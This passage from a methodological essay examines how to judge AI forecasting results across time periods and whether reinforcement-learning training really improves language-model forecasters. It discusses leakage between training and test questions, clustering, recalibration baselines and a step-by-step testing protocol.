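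This problem does not affect rankings on any one date. The Forecasting Research Institute says that converting Brier scores to the index leaves the leaderboard order unchanged. The difference from the market is better for comparisons over time.

Even that difference can change with the period. Dominus found that when the market's Brier score on a question is 0.10 higher, the average forecaster's is only about 0.07 higher. Forecasters therefore tend to look better relative to the market when the market does badly. If this also holds between periods, the rise in the market's average from April to August would improve a typical entry's difference by about 0.007 without any gain in skill. That is more than the 0.0047 separating Cassi from the superforecasters. The effect is weaker for strong entries, and when Dominus adjusted the superforecasters' result for their mix of questions, the result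 moved only from −0.0173 to −0.0179.

The superforecasters' result comes from a single round, so it contains only one draw of the period effect. The human round planned for autumn 2026 would add a second.

Similar caution applies to trends. In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues projected that AI systems would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute reported parity in July 2026, within that interval. It has since explained that the intervals around its trend lines reflect uncertainty in fitting a straight line, not uncertainty about whether progress will stay linear. Like an error bar from a single period, these intervals don't account for the possibility that conditions will change.

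### Testing a result across several periods

The simplest check is to calculate the gap separately for each period and run a t-test on the results. Each event should belong to only one period, so that a long election campaign doesn't count twice. Suppose C and D compete for eight quarters, the seventh of which is a crisis. The gaps, C's score minus D's, are:

−0.02, −0.03, −0.01, −0.02, −0.03, −0.02, 0.07, −0.02

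C leads by 0.01 on average, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.038 to 0.018. The interval is wide because C lost one quarter by a large margin. A single-period error bar omits this variation between quarters. Counting C's seven wins out of eight would hide the size of the one loss.

Leaving out one quarter at a time shows how much the result depends on each. Without the crisis quarter, C's lead grows to 0.021 and the interval narrows to between −0.028 and −0.015. Leaving out any other single quarter gives an interval that still includes zero. The crisis quarter should stay in the main analysis because it is the only evidence of how the forecasters perform in a crisis.

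If the eight quarters had included no crisis, neither check would have given a warning. If each quarter independently has a one in four chance of being a crisis, there is a 10% chance of no crisis in eight quarters and a 32% chance of none in four.

The same methods show that the professionals were ahead of the bots on average across Metaculus's five seasons. The bots' average score is −11.8, with a 95% interval from −21.1 to −2.6 when each season counts as one observation. Leaving out any single season gives an average between −9.8 and −14.5. These results are weak evidence about who is ahead now, since the bots of 2024 are no longer competing.

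When many forecasters take part, an evaluator can also compare their rankings in different periods. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 if the order is identical and close to 0 if the two orders are unrelated. A low value could be due to a regime shift or to too few questions. To tell these apart:

1. Divide each period's events at random into two halves, keeping all the questions about an event together.
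2. Rank the forecasters on each half.
3. Calculate the correlation between two halves of the same period, then between halves of different periods.
4. Repeat with many random divisions and average the results.

If forecasters' scores have a correlation of 0.7 within periods and 0.4 between them, something changed that affected some forecasters more than others. If the correlations are 0.7 and 0.68, sampling error can explain nearly all the change in their relative scores.

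Rank correlation cannot detect a change that affects everyone equally, such as a quarter in which all scores fall by the same amount. It can also stay high when the top forecasters change places, if many weak forecasters always finish near the bottom. It also requires the same forecasters in both periods, and a bot that keeps its name but switches to a new language model is effectively a new entrant.

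Live tournaments produce new periods slowly. FutureSearch (2026), whose agent was leading Metaculus's summer 2026 tournament, calls a live ranking "the slowest feedback loop in AI" and did most of its development on questions that had already resolved. Backtests can cover several periods at once. The evaluator chooses a series of forecast dates, such as the first day of each quarter, and for each date uses only questions that open after it and resolve before the next date, so no question appears in two backtests.

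A model's training cutoff limits how many periods can be used to test it. A model trained on data up to the end of March 2026 could have learned the answers to earlier questions, so by October 2026 only two full quarters would be usable. An older model offers more periods, but its results may not apply to its successors. Its knowledge also becomes more outdated over time, so a steady decline in accuracy may reflect this rather than a regime shift. Testing models with different training cutoffs on the same dates can help to distinguish these explanations.

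Separate forecast dates do not guarantee independent periods. Twelve monthly backtests during one war share no questions, but a forecaster who understood that war may have an advantage in all of them. Using longer periods reduces this dependence but leaves fewer periods to compare.

With dozens of dates, an evaluator can look for changes without deciding in advance where one period ends and the next begins. The economists Raffaella Giacomini and Barbara Rossi devised a fluctuation test for this purpose. It applies the Diebold–Mariano comparison to a moving window:

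1. Average the paired score differences on each date.
2. Choose a window, such as ten consecutive dates out of 33, and calculate the average gap within it.
3. Divide by a standard error that allows for correlation between nearby dates.
4. Move the window forward one date at a time and record the largest ratio, ignoring its sign.

The largest of many ratios is often above 1.96 by chance, so the test needs a higher threshold. For a window covering three-tenths of the dates, the threshold is about 3.0 at the 5% level. ForecastBench had 33 rounds by August 2026, enough to try the test on models that took part in most of them. However, questions from neighbouring rounds often depend on the same events, so the rounds contain less information than the same number of independent rounds would.

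A significant result means that the forecasters were not equally good throughout. The gap between them may not have changed, because a large, constant lead would also pass the threshold. A plot of the moving average shows whether a constant or a changing gap is more likely. The window has to be shorter than the shift it is meant to detect. In the example with C and D, a three-quarter window centred on the crisis has an average gap of only 0.01, compared with 0.07 for the crisis itself.

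## Judging whether training improved a model's forecasting

Developers can train a language model to forecast by rewarding it for good probabilities on questions that have already resolved. They usually test the trained model on questions from one later window and report how much its score improved over the untrained model's. That improvement is an average of paired score differences, so developers need to allow for clusters and periods as they would in any other comparison. They also need to consider that the training and test questions can depend on the same events.

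### How outcomes change the model

*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical training method. The model reads a question and news from before a cutoff date, then writes eight answers, each ending in a probability. Each answer receives a reward that depends on the outcome, such as the negative Brier score. The training program subtracts the average of the eight rewards from each one, then adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine what it writes) to make the above-average answers more likely.

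Suppose there are only four answers, giving 10%, 20%, 30% and 60%, and the question resolves no. The rewards are −0.01, −0.04, −0.09 and −0.36, with an average of −0.125. The update makes the first three answers more likely and the fourth less likely. If the question had resolved yes, the update would have made the 30% and 60% answers more likely instead.

You can't tell from a single outcome which forecast was best reasoned. If an event doesn't happen, a 10% forecast gets a higher reward than a 30% forecast, even if 30% was the better estimate. The effects of luck tend to cancel out over many independent questions, but if one election decides forty of the training questions, its luck affects the updates from all forty in the same way. The effective size of a training set, like that of a test set, can therefore be much smaller than its number of questions.

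### Three explanations for a gain

Suppose a developer trains a model on questions that resolved by the end of March, tests it on questions from April to June, and finds that its Brier score has improved by 0.02.

The model may have become better at weighing evidence, which should help it forecast events of any kind. It may instead have learned about particular events. If it learned from March's questions that a ceasefire was holding, it will do better on April's questions about aid deliveries and prisoner exchanges. Or it may have picked up a habit that suited the period. In a rising market, training rewards high probabilities on questions about whether a share will close higher, and this habit keeps improving the model's scores for as long as the market rises.

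A model's knowledge of particular events and the habits it picked up in training are usually most useful just after training, because a ceasefire from the training period still matters and market conditions have often stayed the same. More questions from just after training would narrow the confidence interval around the gain but would not show what caused it.

In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) found that giving models relevant news articles raised their accuracy by 9% to 18%, even though the articles stopped a month before each question resolved. A model that absorbed some of the same information in training would have an advantage over an untrained model that wasn't given the articles.

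Leaked information can improve a model's score even if it moves a forecast only part of the way towards the outcome. Zhang and Stadie (2026) work out the size of this effect in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*. If the forecast would have been 30% without the leak and the question resolves yes, moving halfway to the outcome, to 65%, cuts the Brier score from 0.49 to 0.12. That is three quarters of the improvement from knowing the answer. Moving 30% of the way gives 51% of it. For a model with an average Brier score of 0.19, moving 30% of the way on about a fifth of the test questions would produce the whole gain of 0.02.

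### Why sorting by date removes only part of the problem

Sorting by date can prevent the worst leakage, in which the model learns things in training that nobody could have known when the test forecast was due. It works only if every training question *resolved* before the first test forecast. A training question that opened earlier may still resolve during the test window.

Mantic, a company that builds AI forecasters, did not separate its questions in this way. *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, published by Thinking Machines in March 2026, describes how Mantic trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 questions dated from August 2024 to December 2025. The test questions came from the second quarter of 2025, in the middle of that range. One asked whether Han Duck-soo would announce his candidacy for president of South Korea before 5 May 2025.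 A training question from later that year could easily include background research that names the candidates. Mantic describes the test questions as unseen, which rules out exact repeats but not related questions.

Leakage may be smaller than the dates suggest. Each training question gives the model only a yes or no as its reward, so this kind of training probably teaches far fewer facts than training a model to reproduce news articles would. However, a few facts about one important event could help with many test questions.

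Even when the training data predates the test questions, the trained model has newer knowledge than the untrained one. This advantage is legitimate, since a live forecaster could have known the same things, but it doesn't show better forecasting skill. It shrinks as the events covered in training become less relevant, or when the untrained model is given the same news.

Training on events in date order raises a separate problem. Paleka and colleagues point out that the model already has information about earlier events when it reaches the next one, so the training only covers forecasting a short way ahead. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes training in date order on more than 100,000 events. Chandak's group compared date order with random order and found no notable difference, but their validation set had 207 questions, too few to detect a small effect. The comparison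 also can't reveal leakage into the test period, because both orderings used the same events.

Paleka and colleagues would ideally penalise memorisation during training. *Scaffolding vs reinforcement finetuning for ai forecasting* describes a similar attempt with OpenAI's o4-mini, in which 60% of the reward depended on accuracy and 40% on the quality of the reasoning. A model that remembers the outcome could still earn the reasoning reward by writing an explanation that cites evidence.

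### Splitting by event, with a gap

A stricter split removes shared events as well as later ones.

1. Group the training and test questions together, using the same clustering rules for both.
2. Choose the date of the first test forecast and leave a gap before it. Keep a training question only if it resolved before the gap began and all its background text is from before then.
3. If a cluster contains both training and test questions, remove its training questions. Removing the test questions instead would leave out the long-running wars and elections that matter most.
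4. Apply the same rules to any validation questions used to choose settings.

The gap between training and test questions should be at least as long as most shocks last. If a developer sorts questions by forecast date, the gap also has to include time for the training questions to resolve. Turtel's questions run for 7 to 90 days, so a 90-day gap between forecast dates would ensure only that all the training questions had resolved by the time the first test question opened.

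A strict split can remove much of the training data. To test on the second quarter of 2025 after a three-month gap, Mantic could have used only training questions that resolved in 2024. If its questions were spread evenly over the 17 months, about 3,000 of the 10,000 would remain. Mantic could have kept them all, apart from those in shared clusters, by testing on questions from the spring of 2026.

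The developer can also measure how much shared events contribute to the improvement by training two copies of the model, one with the training questions related to the test set removed and the other with the same number of unrelated questions removed. If the first copy improves clearly less, the related questions supplied part of the gain. This follows Zhang and Stadie, who prove that backtest scores alone cannot separate leakage from legitimate recent knowledge and recommend comparing the model with a matched one that has not seen the leaked material.

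### What the published gains are based on

The table compares three studies of trained forecasters.

| Study | Training questions | Test questions | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mantic | About 10,000, August 2024 to December 2025 | Second quarter of 2025 | Score up from 38.6 to 45.8 |
| Chandak and colleagues | About 52,000, January 2024 to April 2025 | 302, May to August 2025 | Accuracy up 25 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B |
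| Turtel and colleagues, scoring rules | 7,076, from news between July 2024 and January 2026 | 965, from the same pool | Brier score down from 0.186 to 0.165 |

None of these counts shows how many separate events the test covered.

Mantic used Metaculus's baseline score, a rescaled log score that gives 0 for always answering 50% and 100 for perfect foresight. A rise from 38.6 to 45.8 means that the typical (geometric mean) probability on the actual outcome went from about 65% to 69%. Mantic's text gives neither an interval nor the number of test questions. If there were 200 independent questions, and the paired score differences had a standard deviation of 30 points, the 95% interval for the 7.2-point gain would run from about 3 to 11. If the questions were correlated enough to produce a design effect of 3, the interval would include zero.

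The test questions, which enjeeneer (2026) posted on GitHub, include several obvious groups of similar questions. Of the first 53, five are about whether a company will file for bankruptcy, four about whether a government will schedule an independence referendum, four about whether one online tracker will record a large protest in a given country, four about whether a country will receive a particular US travel advisory, and four about whether a food recall will close. All 17 questions in the first four groups resolved no.

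A lean towards "no" is therefore a serious rival explanation. Suppose training lowered the forecast on each of those 17 questions from 15% to 5% and changed nothing else. The score on each would rise by 16 points, and the average over the 53 questions would rise by 5, which is most of the gain Mantic reported. A developer could probably get a similar effect by adding an instruction to the prompt, like the status-quo advice Metaculus gives its in-house bots.

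One of Mantic's own results counts against this explanation. The model gained only 3 points when it trained without Mantic's research summaries and forecasting tools, but a general lean towards "no" should help with or without research. Knowledge of events should also matter more to a model without research, though that model had less text to learn about events from. Mantic also tracked the test score during training and found that further steps brought no improvement. If it used those scores to choose which version to report, 45.8 is probably slightly too high.

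Chandak and colleagues ran a cleaner test of their model, OpenForecaster. They stopped the training data in April 2025, started the test in May and did not look at the test results until the end. Their questions ask for a short answer, such as a name, with a probability. They wrote the test questions from five news outlets that had not supplied any training questions. This keeps the model from gaining an advantage by learning one newspaper's style, but training and test questions can still cover the same event, since Al Jazeera and *Forbes* can report on the same war. The validation questions came from July 2025, inside the test window, so the researchers may have chosen settings that suited that summer's questions.

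The gain of 25 percentage points is too large to attribute to luck on individual questions. Even if the trained and untrained models differed in correctness on half of the 302 questions, the design effect would have to exceed about 11 before the gain's confidence interval included zero. The cause is less certain, because this was the largest gain the researchers singled out, and the model was an older one with no earlier reinforcement learning, which left it more to learn about both reasoning and recent events. Both versions received the same retrieved articles, which should reduce the advantage from recent knowledge. OpenForecaster also had the highest accuracy by a large margin on another benchmark, FutureX, but on only 86 questions from July and August 2025.

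*Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) reports that training lowered Qwen3-32B's Brier score by 27% and halved its calibration error, the gap between its probabilities and how often the events happened. The trained model, Foresight-32B, also beat an untrained model seven times its size. The scoring-rule study built its questions in the same way but started from GPT-OSS-120B, and training lowered that model's Brier score by 11%. Percentage gains depend heavily on how well the starting model forecasts, and the halved calibration error suggests that simply adjusting Qwen's probabilities could have produced part of the 27%.

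### Five answers to one question

In the scoring-rule study, Turtel and colleagues trained five versions of GPT-OSS-120B, each with a different reward. They asked each version all 965 test questions five times, which gave 4,825 forecasts per version.

The five answers to each question are scored against the same outcome. If a model gives about 25% each time and the question resolves yes, all five score badly. Asking again shows how much the model's answers vary, but not whether 25% was about right. If the paired score differences from the same question have a correlation of 0.8, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.8 = 4.2, so the 4,825 forecasts carry about as much information as 1,150 independent ones. A thousand answers to each question would raise that number only to about 1,200.

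Turtel's team calculated the intervals correctly in this respect, because their bootstrap draws whole questions and keeps all five answers to each one together. For the version trained with the Brier reward, the 95% interval for the change in Brier score runs from −0.031 to −0.012. Assuming a correlation of 0.8 within each question, resampling single answers would have given an interval from about −0.026 to −0.017, less than half as wide.

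However, the bootstrap treats different questions as independent. A peace deal could affect the answers to two example questions: whether Russia and Ukraine will sign a ceasefire before March 2026, and whether the United States will suspend its 50% tariffs on India by the same date. The last column of the table shows the design effect at which each interval would reach zero.

| Reward used in training | Change in Brier score | 95% interval | Design effect that reaches zero |
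|---|---|---|---|
| Log | −0.0207 | −0.0304 to −0.0116 | 5.2 |
| Brier | −0.0213 | −0.0314 to −0.0118 | 5.0 |
| Spherical | −0.0181 | −0.0287 to −0.0079 | 3.1 |
| Beta(2,8) | −0.0184 | −0.0275 to −0.0096 | 4.4 |
| Beta(8,8) | −0.0130 | −0.0258 to −0.0013 | 1.2 |

The Beta(8,8) result would not hold up if the questions were even mildly clustered. The Brier result is more robust. With questions in groups of ten, the correlation within groups would have to be about 0.45 to produce a design effect of 5. But an average correlation of only 0.004 across all pairs of questions would produce the same design effect, and a shock that affected the whole period could easily cause that.

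The split between training and test questions is a larger concern. The researchers follow the leakage-prevention procedures of *Future-as-Label*, but do not state whether they chose the 965 test questions by date, by event or at random. If the split were random and a test question had one related question in the pool, there would be an 88% chance that the related question was in the training set. With four related questions, at least one would almost certainly be there.

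### How much a simple correction could achieve

The untrained model in the scoring-rule study gave badly calibrated probabilities. When Turtel's team sorted its forecasts into ten bands, the mean probability in a band differed by an average of 11 percentage points from the share of its questions that resolved yes. Shifting every forecast by the gap in its band would lower the Brier score by the average squared gap, which is at least 0.11², or about 0.012. That is more than half of the 0.021 improvement from training with the Brier reward.

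This correction uses the test outcomes to choose the shifts, so one fitted on earlier questions would probably achieve less. Still, the researchers' own breakdown supports the same conclusion. It attributes about 58% of the estimated improvement from the Brier reward to less bias, which means the forecasts were closer to the right level on average. It attributes another 37% to better information about which events would happen, and the rest to less random variation.

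The trained versions gave low probabilities much more often. Similar shares of the training questions (73%) and test questions (71.5%) resolved no, so a lower average forecast suited both sets.

Recalibration can't explain all of the improvement, because the model also got better at ranking likely events above unlikely ones, and raising or lowering probabilities without changing their order can't do that. With the Brier reward, the chance that a randomly chosen question that resolved yes received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen question that resolved no rose from 72.5% to 75.1%. In three repeat training runs it was 73.3%, 73.3% and 75.2%, so the improvement in ranking may be smaller than the main run's 2.6 points. Event knowledge also helps with ranking, so it could be the source of the improvement.

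Taking the median of several answers is another easy way to improve the untrained model's forecasts. The median of five answers scored 0.179, compared with 0.186 for single answers, which closes about a third of the gap to the trained model's single answers. With medians for both models, the gain from training was 0.018, down from 0.021 with single answers.

### A protocol for testing a training gain

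A developer should fix the following steps before seeing any test scores.

1. **Compare the trained model with its untrained version.** Give both the same questions, articles, tools and number of answers. Average the score differences within each question first.

2. **Add a recalibrated baseline.** Logistic recalibration multiplies the untrained model's log odds by one number and adds another. Choose both numbers using questions from before the test window, then apply the same procedure to the trained model. Any remaining gain did not come from a general tendency to give probabilities that were too high, too low or too extreme. To catch narrower habits, add simple rules to the baseline, such as the past frequency of yes answers for each question template.

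3. **Split and resample by event.** Remove training questions that share a cluster with the test set, leave a gap, and calculate the interval with whole events as the unit. Report the number of events alongside the number of questions.

4. **Repeat the training.** Random choices during training affect the result. In the main comparison, the Brier reward scored 0.0005 better than the log reward, but over the three repeat runs the log reward was ahead by 0.0011. Run-to-run differences of this size hardly affect a gain of 0.02 over the untrained model, but they make the ranking of rewards unreliable. More runs on the same 965 questions average out luck in training, not luck in the events.

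5. **Test several periods.** Suppose the gains in the four quarters after training are 0.030, 0.018, 0.006 and −0.002. The first would look impressive alone, but the average is 0.013, with a 95% interval from −0.009 to 0.035 when each quarter counts as one observation. A fading gain may point to event knowledge or a habit, but it doesn't prove that outcomes leaked. Zhang and Stadie found that four of five models had a significantly better record against the crowd on earlier questions than on later ones, although every question had resolved after the models' training cutoffs. To keep the distance from training constant, retrain the model with a different end date for each test period.

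6. **Finish with a live check.** Freeze both models and the recalibration, and publish their forecasts before the outcomes are known. By the earlier sample-size formula, detecting a gain of 0.02 takes about 440 independent questions, and more if they are related. A live check prevents the outcomes from leaking into training, but it still covers only one period, so the developer should continue it through several seasons.
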